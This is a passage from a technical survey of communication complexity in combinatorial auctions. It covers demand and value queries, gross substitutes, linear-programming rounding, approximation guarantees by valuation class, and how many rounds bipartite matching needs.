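Ben's valuation satisfies gross substitutes. At prices of $2.50 for the body, $2.50 for the lens and $4 for the tripod, the tripod offers the largest gain, $2, so the procedure adds it first. The body then adds $3 to his value, for a gain of $0.50. The lens would then add only $1, less than its price, so the procedure stops with the body and the tripod. Their surplus of $2.50 is the highest of any bundle.

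Paes Leme shows in *Gross Substitutability* that the greedy procedure is correct at all prices if and only if the valuation satisfies gross substitutes. The procedure fails for Ana at prices of $5, $4 and $4. No single good is worth its price to her, so the procedure stops before it considers the body and lens together.

Diminishing returns don't guarantee that the greedy procedure finds the best bundle either. In the earlier radio mast example, at prices of $11 for north, $11 for south and $3 for middle, the procedure first picks the middle mast, for a surplus of $17. Neither of the other masts is then worth adding, so the procedure stops there, even though the north and south masts together would give a surplus of $18.

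Feldman gives the condition that separates gross substitutes from other submodular valuations. Three goods can be split into a pair and a single good in three ways, and each split's total is the value of the pair plus the value of the single good. Under gross substitutes, at least two splits must tie for the highest total. The same must hold for the amounts that the goods add to any bundle the bidder already has. Ben's three totals are all $12, while those for the masts are $60, $50 and $50, so the masts fail the condition.

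Checking a proposed answer is also easy under gross substitutes. Paes Leme cites a theorem of Gul and Stacchetti that a bundle is demanded if adding one good, removing one, or swapping one for another cannot increase its surplus. With twenty goods, that check takes at most 121 value queries.

Finding a bidder's demand can take many value queries even when the valuation is close to gross substitutes. With twenty goods, the valuation with the hidden bundle differs from an additive one on only one bundle, by 10 percent, but finding what the bidder demands may take 184,755 value queries.

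Some valuations with complements allow a similar shortcut. Feldman describes a variant of the greedy procedure for a wider class called ultra valuations. It keeps adding the best remaining good, even at a loss, until it has added them all, and then picks the best bundle formed along the way. Suppose a device needs any two of three interchangeable batteries and is worth $10 when it runs. At battery prices of $2, $3 and $4, the original procedure buys nothing, because one battery is useless alone. The variant forms bundles of one, two and three batteries, with surpluses of −$2, $5 and $1, and correctly picks the two cheapest batteries.

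Baldwin, Dütting and colleagues (2026) go further in *Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types*, which is mainly about paying an agent to carry out a set of tasks. Their method works when there is a short, known list of the ways a small price change can alter what the bidder demands. The auctioneer starts at prices so high that the bidder wants nothing, then moves to the target prices one good at a time. Each move changes the demanded bundle at most once, and the list leaves few enough candidates to check with value queries.

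This includes the class of valuations under which a bidder may exchange small packages of complementary goods. Ana's valuation is in this class, with packages of up to two goods. When the body's price falls to $5, she still wants nothing. When the lens's price then falls to $4, the body and lens are worth buying together. Lowering the tripod's price to $4 doesn't change her choice, so the method finds the pair that the greedy procedure misses.

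### Item prices and bundle prices

An auctioneer can find the best allocation with far fewer queries using bundle prices than item prices, even if each bidder wants only a short list of bundles. To show this, Blum and colleagues arrange the goods in a square grid. One bidder will pay $1 for any complete row, and the other will pay $1 for any complete column. Since every row crosses every column, no allocation can satisfy both. They then toss a coin for each good. The row bidder also accepts the set of all goods that came up heads, and the column bidder accepts the set that came up tails. The auctioneer can now satisfy both bidders, but doesn't know how the coins fell. With 400 goods, each bidder has only 21 acceptable bundles.

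If the row bidder buys anything at the item prices in a query, it names the cheapest acceptable bundle. That bundle is very unlikely to be the heads, which include about half of all the goods. In each row, the heads have at least an even chance of making up at least half the row's price. If they do so in two rows, they cost at least as much as the cheapest row, and the answer need not reveal them. With 400 goods, any given query has at most about a 1 in 50,000 chance of revealing the heads, so the auctioneer needs at least 25,000 queries on average. With 100 goods, the same bound is only 46 queries.

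With bundle prices, the auctioneer can charge $1 for any bundle that contains a complete row and nothing for any other bundle. The row bidder then gets no surplus from a row and almost certainly names the heads, perhaps with some extra goods. To remove the extras, the auctioneer drops one good at a time and uses a value query to check whether the smaller bundle is still worth $1. Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, give a general method for bidders who each have a list of bundles and values. The number of queries and the total communication are both polynomial in the number of goods and the length of these lists.

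The prices in this example are easy to communicate because the auctioneer lists only the twenty rows. In this format, an unlisted bundle costs as much as the most expensive listed bundle inside it, or nothing if there is none. To charge $1 per good for twenty goods, the auctioneer could announce just twenty item prices, but this format requires listing all 1,048,575 non-empty bundles, since each costs more than any smaller bundle inside it.

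Blumrosen and Nisan prove that item prices can be more efficient than bundle prices when the length of the price list is counted. In their example, two bidders value each good at $3, and each may have one special bundle worth an extra $1 or $2. At item prices slightly above $3, a bidder names its special bundle if it has one and buys nothing otherwise. If the two special bundles conflict, the auctioneer can raise the price of one good in each to find out which has the larger bonus. With bundle prices in the list format, any auction that always finds the best allocation needs queries whose total length is exponential in √m. The proof shows that shorter price lists could be turned into a small three-layer circuit that detects whether more than half of its inputs are on, which contradicts Johan Håstad's earlier proof that such a circuit must be exponentially large.

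The result depends on how the auctioneer writes down the prices, and other formats have their own weaknesses. Lahaie and Parkes consider polynomials, in which each term adds an amount for having a particular set of goods. With m goods, a polynomial needs only m terms for additive values, while the list format needs 2^m − 1 entries. For a bidder who is satisfied with any single good, the polynomial needs 2^m − 1 terms and the list needs only m entries.

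### The bidder's effort

Blumrosen and Nisan place no limit on the work a bidder does to answer a query. Suppose the bidder with the hidden bundle is a company that runs a planning model to value each bundle and does not know in advance which one is special. To answer the demand query at $2.10 per good, the company must do the search that the auctioneer avoided, which could take 184,755 runs. A company whose valuation satisfies gross substitutes could answer with the greedy procedure in at most 210 runs. For some other valuations, including some with short descriptions, computing the demanded bundle is NP-hard.

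## How much of the best welfare can a manageable number of queries secure?

A polynomial number of queries is not always enough to find the best allocation, but it can guarantee a share of that allocation's welfare. If all valuations are subadditive, demand queries guarantee at least half of the maximum welfare, regardless of the number of goods and bidders. The guaranteed share falls to roughly 1/√m for general valuations, where m is the number of goods. Both guarantees assume truthful answers and unlimited rounds. The known guarantees are much weaker for deterministic auctions that give bidders an incentive to answer truthfully.

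Most of these guarantees come from the same method. The auctioneer solves an easier problem, in which bidders may hold fractions of bundles, and then turns the fractions into an allocation of whole bundles.

### Letting bidders hold fractions

Let x_{i,S} be the fraction of bundle S that bidder i holds. The configuration linear program is to

maximize Σ_{i,S} x_{i,S} · v_i(S)

subject to these constraints:

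- For every good j, the fractions of all bundles that contain j add up to at most 1: Σ_{i, S∋j} x_{i,S} ≤ 1.
- For every bidder i, the fractions of all its bundles add up to at most 1: Σ_S x_{i,S} ≤ 1.
- No fraction is negative.

An ordinary allocation satisfies all of these, with every fraction equal to 0 or 1, so the program's maximum is at least the benchmark.

The program's maximum can be higher than the welfare of the best allocation. In the earlier market without clearing prices, Ana would pay $10 for the body and lens together and nothing for either alone, while Ben would pay $7 for either one and nothing more for both. The best allocation gives Ana both goods, for a welfare of $10. In the program, Ana can hold half of the pair while Ben holds half of the body and half of the lens, for a total of $5 + $3.50 + $3.50 = $12.

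Every linear program has a dual, which here is a minimization problem with the same optimal value. This one has a price p_j for each good and a surplus (or utility) u_i for each bidder. It is to

minimize Σ_j p_j + Σ_i u_i

subject to u_i + Σ_{j∈S} p_j ≥ v_i(S) for every bidder i and every bundle S, with no price or surplus below zero.

The constraint means that bidder i cannot gain more than u_i from any bundle at these prices. The proof of optimality in the three-good camera market was a solution to this dual, with prices totaling $13 and surpluses of $1 and $2. In the two-good market, prices of $5 each and surpluses of $0 for Ana and $2 for Ben add up to $12, so no fractional allocation is worth more than $12.

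The gap between $12 and $10 also measures how far this market is from having clearing prices. *Minimal Regret Walrasian Equilibria for Combinatorial Markets* (Duguet, Harks and colleagues, 2026) defines a bidder's regret as the extra surplus the bidder would get from its favorite bundle at the stated prices, compared with its assigned bundle. The paper shows that, under free disposal, the smallest possible total regret equals the gap. At $5 each, Ana gets both goods and has no regret, while Ben gets nothing and has a regret of $2. If the gap is zero, clearing prices exist, as they always do under gross substitutes.

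### One demand query checks all of a bidder's constraints

The dual has only m + n unknowns but exponentially many constraints, one for each combination of bidder and bundle. The auctioneer cannot write them down, because each contains a value that only the bidder knows. Blumrosen and Nisan show how demand queries overcome both problems.

To check whether proposed prices and surpluses satisfy every constraint, the auctioneer sends each bidder a demand query at those prices. The bidder names the bundle that gives it the largest surplus. If this bundle satisfies its constraint, all the bidder's other bundles satisfy theirs too. If it does not, the auctioneer has found a violated constraint. The auctioneer also needs the value of the named bundle, which takes one value query or up to mt more demand queries.

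In the two-good market, suppose the auctioneer proposes prices of $4 each and a surplus of $1 for each bidder, for a total of $10. Ana names both goods, which would give her a surplus of $10 − $8 = $2. This is more than $1, so the proposal violates the constraint for Ana and the pair.

The ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, can solve the dual using only such checks. It maintains a region shaped like a stretched ball that contains the best solution, and tests the center. If the center violates a constraint, the method rules out everything on one side of the center and draws a smaller region around the rest. If the center satisfies every constraint, the method rules out the points with a higher total. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of goods, the number of bidders and the number of bits in a value.

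The auctioneer still needs the fractions x_{i,S}, each of which corresponds to one dual constraint. The ellipsoid method encounters only polynomially many constraints and would have run the same way without the others, so the auctioneer can set the fractions for those other constraints to zero and solve the small program that remains. Blumrosen and Nisan present this as an analysis of what demand queries can do, not as a practical auction.

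Under gross substitutes, the program's maximum equals the benchmark. Blumrosen and Nisan cite auctions with rising item prices that find the best allocation. Value queries are also enough, because the greedy procedure can use them to answer each demand query.

### Turning fractions into an allocation

For other valuations, the auctioneer has to round the fractions into an allocation that gives each good to at most one bidder. If rounding preserves at least half of the program's value, the allocation has at least half of the benchmark welfare.

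The obvious method, giving each good to a random bidder with probabilities equal to the bidders' fractions of that good, can lose most of the welfare, as Feige (2007) shows in *On Maximizing Welfare when Utility Functions are Subadditive*. Suppose 10,000 goods come in 100 blocks of 100, and each of 100 bidders values a bundle at the largest number of goods it contains from any one block. Giving each bidder a block achieves a welfare of 10,000, and so does the fractional solution in which each bidder holds one hundredth of every block. But assigning each good at random typically gives a bidder no more than four or five goods from any block, so welfare is only a few hundred.

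Feige therefore has each bidder i draw a whole tentative bundle, choosing S with probability x_{i,S}. The expected total value of these bundles equals the value of the fractional solution. But several bidders may draw the same good, so the auctioneer needs a rule for who gets it.

For XOS valuations, the rule only needs to give each bidder a good chance of keeping each good in its bundle. If a bidder keeps each good with probability at least q, it keeps at least a fraction q of the bundle's value on average, even if it tends to lose certain goods together. This is because an XOS valuation is the maximum of several additive valuations. One of these gives the bundle its full value, and under it the goods the bidder keeps are worth at least a fraction q of that value on average. The bidder's actual value for those goods is at least as high.

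Suppose N bidders each hold 1/N of a good. Each independently draws the good with probability 1/N, and a fair lottery picks the winner among those who draw it. The probability that nobody draws it is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at most 1/e, or about 37 percent. Each bidder therefore wins the good with probability at least 0.63/N, so a bidder who draws it keeps it at least 63 percent of the time.

When bidders hold unequal fractions of a good, a fair lottery disadvantages the one with the smaller fraction. If two bidders hold 80 and 20 percent, the smaller holder faces a rival 80 percent of the time and so keeps a good it has drawn only 60 percent of the time. Feige's rule instead gives each of the two a chance of winning a contested good equal to the other's fraction, so the smaller holder wins with probability 80 percent. Each bidder then keeps a good it has drawn 84 percent of the time. The worst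 case for two bidders is an even split, where each keeps 75 percent. As the number of bidders grows, the worst case falls toward 1 − 1/e, an approximation factor of e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira proved that no protocol with polynomial communication can guarantee a better factor for XOS valuations.

Subadditive valuations need a different rule. In the earlier example, any one or two of three goods are worth $1 and all three are worth $2. A bidder who loses one good at random keeps each good with probability two thirds but keeps only half of the value. Feige shows that settling each contested good separately can lose more than any constant factor.

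His solution is to coordinate the decisions across a large network of scenarios. In each scenario, every bidder has drawn a tentative bundle. For each bidder, a line connects the scenario to another in which that bidder has drawn the same bundle.

For each good, the lines whose bundles contain it form small trees. This is because the fractions of a good add up to at most 1, so on average at most one such line meets each scenario, and chains of lines soon end. The auctioneer chooses a root for each tree and points every line away from it. In each scenario, the good goes to the bidder whose line points there.

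At most one of these lines points at any scenario, so two bidders never receive the same good. Each line points at one of its two ends, so the bidder gets each good in its bundle in one of the two connected scenarios. The parts it gets in the two scenarios make up the whole bundle. By subadditivity, their values add up to at least the bundle's value, so the bidder keeps at least half of that value on average. The auctioneer picks one scenario at random and only has to work out the small part of the network around it. The rounding uses only the fractions, so it requires no further queries.

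With two bidders, giving everything to one of them at random secures half of the best welfare on average without any queries. Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Complement-Free Couples Must Communicate*, prove that two subadditive bidders need communication exponential in √m to guarantee a share of 1/2 + 6/log2 m, where m is the number of goods. This limit matters only in very large markets. At 4,096 goods, the formula gives 100 percent, so the theorem rules out only a guarantee of full efficiency. At 10,000 goods, it rules out only guarantees of about 95 percent or more.

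### A tiny gain for submodular bidders

Submodular valuations are XOS, so rounding secures about 63 percent for them too. Lehmann and colleagues showed that the auctioneer can secure half of the benchmark with value queries by giving out the goods one at a time, each to the bidder whose bundle it adds most to. Jan Vondrák later used value queries to reach 1 − 1/e, the same share as rounding. Dobzinski and Vondrák (2012) note in *On the Hardness of Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* that polynomially many value queries cannot do better.

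Demand queries can secure slightly more than 1 − 1/e of the best welfare in submodular markets, though the proven gain is too small to matter in practice. In what seem to be the worst cases for rounding, about 37 percent of the goods are in nobody's tentative bundle. Giving these away is not always enough to beat 1 − 1/e. *The Submodular Welfare Problem with Demand Queries* (Feige and Vondrák, 2010) describes submodular markets in which no rule for contested and leftover goods does so if each bidder draws only one bundle. The paper improves on 1 − 1/e by having each bidder draw two tentative bundles and combine parts of both. Its proof raises the guaranteed share by about 10^−12, and a more technical version raises it by 10^−5.

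The best achievable guarantee is unknown, but Dobzinski and Vondrák prove that no type of query can guarantee more than 1 − 1/(2e), about 82 percent, of the best welfare with polynomial communication. Rounding this linear program cannot guarantee even that much, since Feige and Vondrák give a market in which the best allocation achieves only about 78 percent of the program's value. For two submodular bidders, Ezra and colleagues put the best known guarantee at 13/17 (76 percent) and the proven upper limit at 17/18 (94 percent).

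For XOS valuations that are not submodular, value queries do far worse than demand queries. Feige gives an example with a million goods, in which a bidder has a hidden bundle T of 1,000 goods. The bidder's value for a bundle S is the larger of 100 + |S|/1,000 and the number of goods that S shares with T. T is therefore worth 1,000, while 1,000 goods chosen at random are typically worth 101. If T is chosen at random, S is expected to contain |S|/1,000 of T's goods, and a value query for S reveals something about T only if S contains over 100 more than that. The chance of this is below one in 100 million for any S.

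### Why complements cost so much

Rounding works when part of a bundle still has value to the bidder. With complements, losing a single good can make the rest worthless. A construction in Feige's paper shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 100 towns with a road between every pair, and 50 bus companies want licenses for the 4,950 roads. A company values a bundle at 2 if it contains all 99 roads out of some town, and any other non-empty bundle at 1. These valuations are subadditive.

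In the linear program, every company can hold one hundredth of each town's roads, for a total value of 100. But any two towns share a road, so only one company can have all the roads out of a town. The best allocation is worth 2 + 49 = 51, about half of the program's value. If an incomplete set of roads is worth nothing, the program's value is still 100, but the best allocation is worth only 2. The loss grows from a factor of about 2 to a factor of 50, which is about √(m/2).

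For general valuations, Blumrosen and Nisan therefore use a greedy auction instead of rounding:

1. Ask each remaining bidder which bundle of the remaining goods is worth the most per good.
2. Give the bidder with the highest value per good its bundle, and remove that bidder and those goods.
3. Repeat until no goods or no bidders remain.
4. If giving everything to a single bidder would achieve more welfare, do that instead.

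Step 1 uses relative-demand queries, which the auctioneer can replace with polynomially many demand queries. The approximation factor is the smaller of n and 4√m. The proof divides the bundles in the best allocation into large ones, with more than √m goods, and small ones. There are fewer than √m large bundles, and step 4 ensures that none is worth more than the auction's final welfare, so together they are worth at most √m times that welfare.

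A small bundle T remains available to its bidder until the auction gives that bidder another bundle or gives away one of T's goods. The bundle S whose allocation blocks T is worth at least as much per good as T. If S has s goods, it can block at most s small bundles by taking their goods, and one more by removing its own bidder. The per-good values of the small bundles that S blocks therefore add up to at most (s + 1)/s times the value of S, and so to at most twice that value. Since each small bundle has at most √m goods, all the small bundles together are worth at most 2√m times the final welfare. Either the large or the small bundles make up at least half of the benchmark, so the benchmark is at most 4√m times the final welfare.

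For an auction of 100 licenses, 4√m is 40, so with fewer than 40 bidders this guarantee is no better than that of giving everything to the highest bidder. Ezra and colleagues list a better factor of √(2m), about 14 here, which comes from rounding the linear program.

Value queries secure much less. Blumrosen and Nisan consider a market with k bidders and m goods, where each bidder has a hidden bundle of m/k goods and no two of these bundles overlap. A bidder values a bundle at 1 if it contains their hidden bundle or more than half of all goods, and at 0 otherwise. The best allocation has welfare k. But a value query about half of the goods or fewer finds the bidder's hidden bundle with probability at most 2^(−m/k), which is one in 2^100 with 10,000 goods and 100 bidders. An auctioneer who has found no hidden bundle cannot tell this market from one where the best allocation has welfare 1.

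One demand query can find the hidden bundle, as in the earlier example, here at a price slightly below 1/100 per good. Value queries have a realistic chance of finding hidden bundles only if the bundles are as small as about log2 m goods. This is why no auction with polynomially many value queries can achieve a factor below the order of m/log m. For 10,000 goods, ignoring constants, m/log m is about 750, compared with 100 for √m.

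Qiu and Weinberg (2024) reach this limit in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*. An older method splits the goods into about log2 m blocks, asks for the value of every combination of blocks, and allocates each block whole. Qiu and Weinberg form the blocks in many different ways. For any log2 m goods, at least one of these divisions is likely to put each good in a different block, so the auctioneer can give the most important goods to the right bidders. A related method achieves a factor of order √(m/log m) for subadditive valuations.

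### The guarantees by class

The table gives approximation factors for polynomially many queries. The last column gives the lowest factor that has not yet been ruled out when the auctioneer may ask any type of query.

| Valuations | Demand queries | Value queries | Limit for any queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| gross substitutes | Blumrosen and Nisan: 1 | Blumrosen and Nisan: 1 | 1 |
| submodular | Feige and Vondrák: just below 1.58 | Dobzinski and Vondrák: 1.58 | Dobzinski and Vondrák: 1.23 |
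| XOS | Feige: 1.58 | Qiu and Weinberg: order √(m/log m) | Ezra and colleagues: 1.58 |
| subadditive | Feige: 2 | Qiu and Weinberg: order √(m/log m) | Ezra and colleagues: 2 |
| general | Blumrosen and Nisan: order √m | Qiu and Weinberg: order m/log m | Nisan and Segal: about √m |

All the value-query factors are the best possible, up to constant factors where the table gives only an order of growth. The demand-query factors have not changed for over a decade, and *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) still cites the same results for every class. Only the submodular row has a substantial gap between what demand queries achieve and what theorems rule out.

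### Adding bidders with short descriptions

*The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) shows that adding single-minded bidders can lower the welfare guarantee, even though each can describe its preferences in one line. The paper calls a bidder succinct if it can communicate its whole valuation in polynomially many bits.

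With n subadditive bidders and any polynomial number of succinct ones, the auctioneer can achieve an approximation factor of 3 − 2/n. The succinct bidders report their full valuations, and the auctioneer chooses the better of two plans. One plan ignores the succinct bidders and uses Feige's method for the others. The other includes all the succinct bidders but only one subadditive bidder, who sees the reports and computes the best allocation. The auctioneer tries each subadditive bidder in this role.

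Suppose there are four subadditive bidders, and the succinct bidders contribute 20 percent of the benchmark. Feige's method secures half of the remaining 80 percent, or 40 percent of the benchmark. Serving the succinct bidders and the most valuable subadditive bidder also secures at least 40 percent, because that bidder contributes at least a quarter of the 80 percent. For any other division of the benchmark, one of the two plans guarantees more. The factor is therefore 2.5, which matches the formula for n = 4.

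For XOS and succinct bidders, Qiu and colleagues achieve a factor of 2 by rounding. They combine the succinct bidders into one bidder, whose value for a bundle is the most welfare the succinct bidders could get from it. This combined bidder may have complements, so one coin toss decides whether it keeps all or none of its tentative bundle. The XOS bidders then take turns in a fixed order. When a bidder's turn comes, each good is still free with probability at least one half, because earlier bidders keep each good they draw with probability only one half. The auctioneer can therefore set the odds so that each XOS bidder also keeps each good it draws with probability one half.

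Both factors are essentially the best possible when there are many bidders of each type. For XOS bidders, the proof arranges the goods in a grid. Each XOS bidder has its own row and a long private list of small sets of columns, and it wants the goods where its row meets the columns of one of these sets. The XOS bidders therefore never compete with each other for a good. Each single-minded bidder wants one whole column. If a set of columns appears on every XOS bidder's list, the auctioneer can satisfy almost everyone by giving those columns to the XOS bidders and the rest to the single-minded bidders. But finding that set takes exponential communication. Without it, the auctioneer can do little better than satisfy one group and neglect the other, which loses about half of the welfare.

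In the proof for subadditive bidders, each column is also a hard market by itself. Even if the auctioneer gives all the goods to the subadditive bidders, it can secure only about half of the welfare they could get, which raises the limit from 2 to 3.

The guarantee stays the same when there are only a few single-minded bidders. With ten of them, the auctioneer can try all 1,024 possible sets of winners, use Feige's method to divide the remaining goods each time, and keep the factor of 2 for subadditive valuations. The guarantee gets worse only when the number of single-minded bidders grows faster than log m. But a single additional bidder with a general valuation raises the limits to 2 for XOS markets and 3 for subadditive ones, because its valuation can combine those of many single-minded bidders.

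## How many rounds of questions are needed?

The guarantees in the previous section allow any number of rounds. The ellipsoid method, for example, bases each set of prices on the answers to earlier queries, so each of its many steps needs a new round. An auctioneer with time for only a few rounds gets a weaker guarantee, though each added round improves it considerably.

The trade-off is easiest to see in a market with n bidders and n goods, where each bidder wants only one good from a private list of acceptable ones. Every acceptable good is worth 1 to the bidder, so welfare is the number of bidders who get one, and maximizing it is the problem computer scientists call bipartite matching. A full report takes one bit per good, so it is not exponentially long, but with a million goods it still takes a million bits per bidder, while naming one good takes 20. The question is how much welfare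 the auctioneer can achieve if each bidder names only one good per round.

*The Demand Query Model for Bipartite Matching* (Nisan, 2019) describes a demand query in this market as, in effect, showing the bidder a ranking of the goods from cheapest to most expensive. At prices below 1, a bidder buys its cheapest acceptable good, so its answer identifies the first acceptable good in the ranking and reveals that every good ranked above it is unacceptable.

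### Naming a good at random

If each bidder names an arbitrary acceptable good, they may all name the same one. Somewhat longer messages don't solve this problem. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that any deterministic protocol in which each bidder sends l bits in a single round has an approximation factor of at least n/(8l + 4 log2 n), where n is the number of bidders. With a million bidders and 20 bits each, this bound is about 4,200.

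If each bidder instead names a random good from its list, the factor falls to the order of √n, which is 1,000 for a million bidders. To see why it isn't lower, suppose all million bidders accept the same 1,000 popular goods, and each also accepts one special good that nobody else wants. The best allocation gives every bidder its special good. But each bidder picks at random from 1,001 goods, so only about 1,000 bidders name their special good. Another 1,000 get popular goods, so total welfare is about 2,000.

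A bidder can't improve on this by choosing more cleverly, because it doesn't know which of its goods are popular. Using a similar market, Dobzinski and colleagues show that no one-round protocol achieves a factor better than about n^(1/2−2ε), even if it is randomized and each bidder sends n^ε bits.

A second round solves the problem in this example. After the first round, the popular goods are gone, and every remaining bidder names its special good.

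### Repeating the random choice

The protocol of Dobzinski and colleagues for r rounds repeats the same steps in each round:

1. Each bidder without a good names a random acceptable good among those still free.
2. The auctioneer goes through these bidders in a fixed order and gives each one the good it named, unless an earlier bidder has just taken it.

Step 1 takes one demand query per bidder, with the free goods ranked first, in random order. With n bidders, the approximation factor after r rounds is of order n^(1/(r+1)). For a million bidders, ignoring constants, it is 1,000 after one round, 100 after two and about 32 after three.

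The proof for two rounds goes roughly as follows. Suppose the best allocation would serve all one million bidders. When a bidder's turn comes, some of the goods it could have named in that round are already gone. If at least 1 percent of those goods are still available, the bidder has at least a 1 percent chance of getting one. If half of the bidders have such a chance in one of the rounds, about 5,000 of them get a good.

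Otherwise, for at least half of the bidders, the list of free goods shrinks more than a hundredfold in each round while they remain unserved. If an unserved bidder in this group still has a good on its list at the end, the list must have started with at least 10,000 goods, and nearly all of these now belong to others. If no unserved bidder in this group has any goods left, the goods that the best allocation would have given them also belong to others, and the protocol has served hundreds of thousands of bidders. In both cases, welfare is at least a constant times 10,000, which is one hundredth of the benchmark.

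This argument counts only a bidder's best round. In *Bipartite Matching with Few Rounds of Demand Queries*, Mehra, Mukhopadhyay and Shah (2026) add up a bidder's chances over all rounds and find that the same protocol achieves a factor of order n^(1/(r+1))/r. They also describe markets in which the protocol does no better than this.

### An ascending auction with random answers

The auctioneer can get close to the best allocation by raising prices. In the standard ascending auction for this market, bidders without a good respond one at a time. Each names its cheapest acceptable good and takes it from whoever holds it, and the good's price rises by a small step ε. This can take n/ε steps. Dobzinski and colleagues let all bidders without a good respond at once. Each names a random good among its cheapest acceptable ones, as long as the price is below 1, and each named good goes to one of the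 bidders who named it. After a number of rounds proportional to (log n)/ε², the expected welfare is within a factor of 1 + ε of the benchmark.

Random choices make this fast because they keep the bidders from all naming the same good. When a bidder's turn comes, either others have just taken at least half of its cheapest goods, raising those goods' prices, or the bidder has at least an even chance of getting a good, which raises that good's price. A bidder's set of cheapest goods can halve at most log2 n times at each price, and each price can rise only about 1/ε times, so both kinds of progress must soon end. By then almost every bidder either has a good that is within ε of its best option or finds that all its acceptable goods cost 1. The prices are nearly clearing prices, so the allocation is nearly the best.

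With a million bidders and price steps of 0.1, the proof shows that reaching 80 percent of the benchmark takes at most about 8,000 rounds on average. The standard auction could take ten million steps.

### Limits for every protocol

Alon, Nisan and colleagues gave the first lower bound for more than one round in *Welfare Maximization with Limited Interaction* (2015). They prove that with n bidders, r rounds cannot achieve an approximation factor better than order n^(1/5^(r+1)), even if each bidder sends that many bits in every round. A constant factor therefore takes at least on the order of log log n rounds. The bound is weak in practice, since for a million bidders the formula gives a factor of only 1.7 for one round and 1.1 for two.

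A stronger bound follows from *A rounds vs. communication tradeoff for multi-party set disjointness* (Braverman and Oshman, 2017), which studies how many bits several players must exchange to learn whether their sets share an element. Mehra and colleagues report that the result implies that matching bidders to goods within a constant factor in r rounds takes at least on the order of n^(1+1/r)/r⁴ bits. If each bidder sends only a few bits per round, they need on the order of log n/log log n rounds.

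These two bounds apply to messages of every kind. Mehra and colleagues work directly with demand queries, which makes the proof much simpler. They show that with order n queries per round, no r-round protocol achieves a factor better than order n^(1/(2r))/r. The table gives the values of the formulas for a million bidders, ignoring constants.

| Rounds | Random protocol, original bound | Random protocol, improved bound | Limit for any demand-query protocol |
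|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 16 |
| 3 | 32 | 11 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.0 | none |

For a constant factor, the limit and the protocol match, so the number of rounds needed is on the order of log n/log log n. Alon and colleagues had believed that log n rounds were necessary, but the improved analysis shows that slightly fewer are enough for any fixed factor above 2.

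The auctioneer needs fewer rounds if each round allows more queries. With n bidders, achieving a constant-factor approximation in r rounds takes at least n^(1/r)/r² and at most n^(1/r)/r queries per bidder in each round, again ignoring constants. For a million bidders, these bounds give a million queries per bidder with one round, 250 to 500 per round with two rounds, and 11 to 33 per round with three.

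### Popular, middling and rare goods

The lower bound of Mehra and colleagues comes from a random market with r + 1 layers of goods, from the most popular to the least. For two rounds and a million bidders, the layers are:

| Layer | Number of goods | Bidders who accept each good |
|---|---|---|
| popular | about 32,000 | all 1,000,000 |
| middling | about 32,000 | about 1,000 |
| rare | about 937,000 | about 1 |

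The auctioneer doesn't know which layer a good is in. The popular and middling goods can serve at most about 63,000 bidders, so to serve many more, the auctioneer has to find out who accepts the rare goods.

In the first round, about one good in 32 is popular, so a typical demand query goes only about 32 places down the ranking before the bidder accepts a good. A million queries therefore test about 32 million bidder-good pairs. Each rare good has a one-in-a-million chance of being acceptable to a given bidder, so the queries find only about 32 pairs in which a rare good is acceptable to the bidder.

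The auctioneer also learns from the refusals. But since 999 out of 1,000 bidders refuse a middling good, it takes about 1,000 refusals to tell a rare good from a middling one. With 32 million refusals, the auctioneer can identify at most about 32,000 rare goods.

In the second round, each of the other goods still has at least about a 1 in 32 chance of being middling, and therefore at least about a 1 in 32,000 chance of being acceptable to a given bidder. A query therefore gets about 32,000 places down the ranking, and a million queries find about 32,000 acceptable pairs that involve rare goods.

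All these amounts grow like n^(3/4), while the best allocation serves a fixed share of the n bidders, so the factor grows like n^(1/4). At a million bidders, the constants are still too large for this growth to show, because the amounts above add up to about 127,000 bidders, more than the minimum of 100,000 that the best allocation is guaranteed to serve.

For two rounds, a gap remains between this limit of order n^(1/4) and the random protocol's factor of order n^(1/3). The random protocol ignores refusals, which a better protocol might exploit. Mehra and colleagues show how this could work in the layered market. In the first round, the auctioneer divides half of the bidders into large groups and starts every ranking in a group with the same small random set of goods. If nobody in the group accepts any of these goods, they are almost certainly all rare. In the second round, the auctioneer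 puts the goods identified as rare at the top of the rankings for the other half of the bidders.

This method achieves a factor of order n^(1/4) log n in the layered market, so proving a substantially stronger limit for two rounds would require a different market. Nobody has found a protocol that makes similar use of refusals in every market.

### Without randomness

If neither the auctioneer nor the bidders use randomness, a constant-factor approximation takes about √n rounds of n demand queries each, where n is the number of bidders and logarithmic factors are ignored. For a million bidders, that is about 1,000 rounds. Nisan had proved a lower bound of about n^(1/3), or 100 rounds in this example. Mehra and colleagues raised the bound to about √n and found a protocol that matches it.

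The lower bound uses an adversary that chooses the bidders' lists during the auction. Because the auctioneer's method is deterministic, the adversary can predict every ranking in the coming round. It picks a small set of goods that includes one near the top of almost every ranking, and makes these goods acceptable to nearly every bidder. Almost all the answers then name goods from that set.

Over r rounds, these sets contain only about r² goods in total. The auctioneer can't tell whether the other goods are acceptable to nobody or to most bidders. If they are acceptable to nobody, at most about r² bidders can get an acceptable good. If they are acceptable to most bidders, at least about half of all bidders can. The auctioneer must choose the same allocation in both cases, so its factor is at least on the order of n/r². Random rankings defeat this adversary because the adversary can't predict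 which goods will be near the top.

The matching protocol serves the bidders in batches of √n, so a million bidders form 1,000 batches of 1,000. Each bidder in a batch names √n acceptable goods that are still available, or all of them if there are fewer. This takes about log n rounds. The auctioneer can then serve the whole batch without further questions, because earlier bidders in the batch can take at most √n − 1 of the goods on any bidder's list. The protocol achieves at least half of the benchmark.

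### An exact matching

Nisan also shows how to find the best allocation exactly with on the order of n^(3/2) demand queries. The auctioneer first runs the standard ascending auction with price steps of 1/√n. This takes on the order of n^(3/2) queries and serves at most √n fewer bidders than the best allocation.

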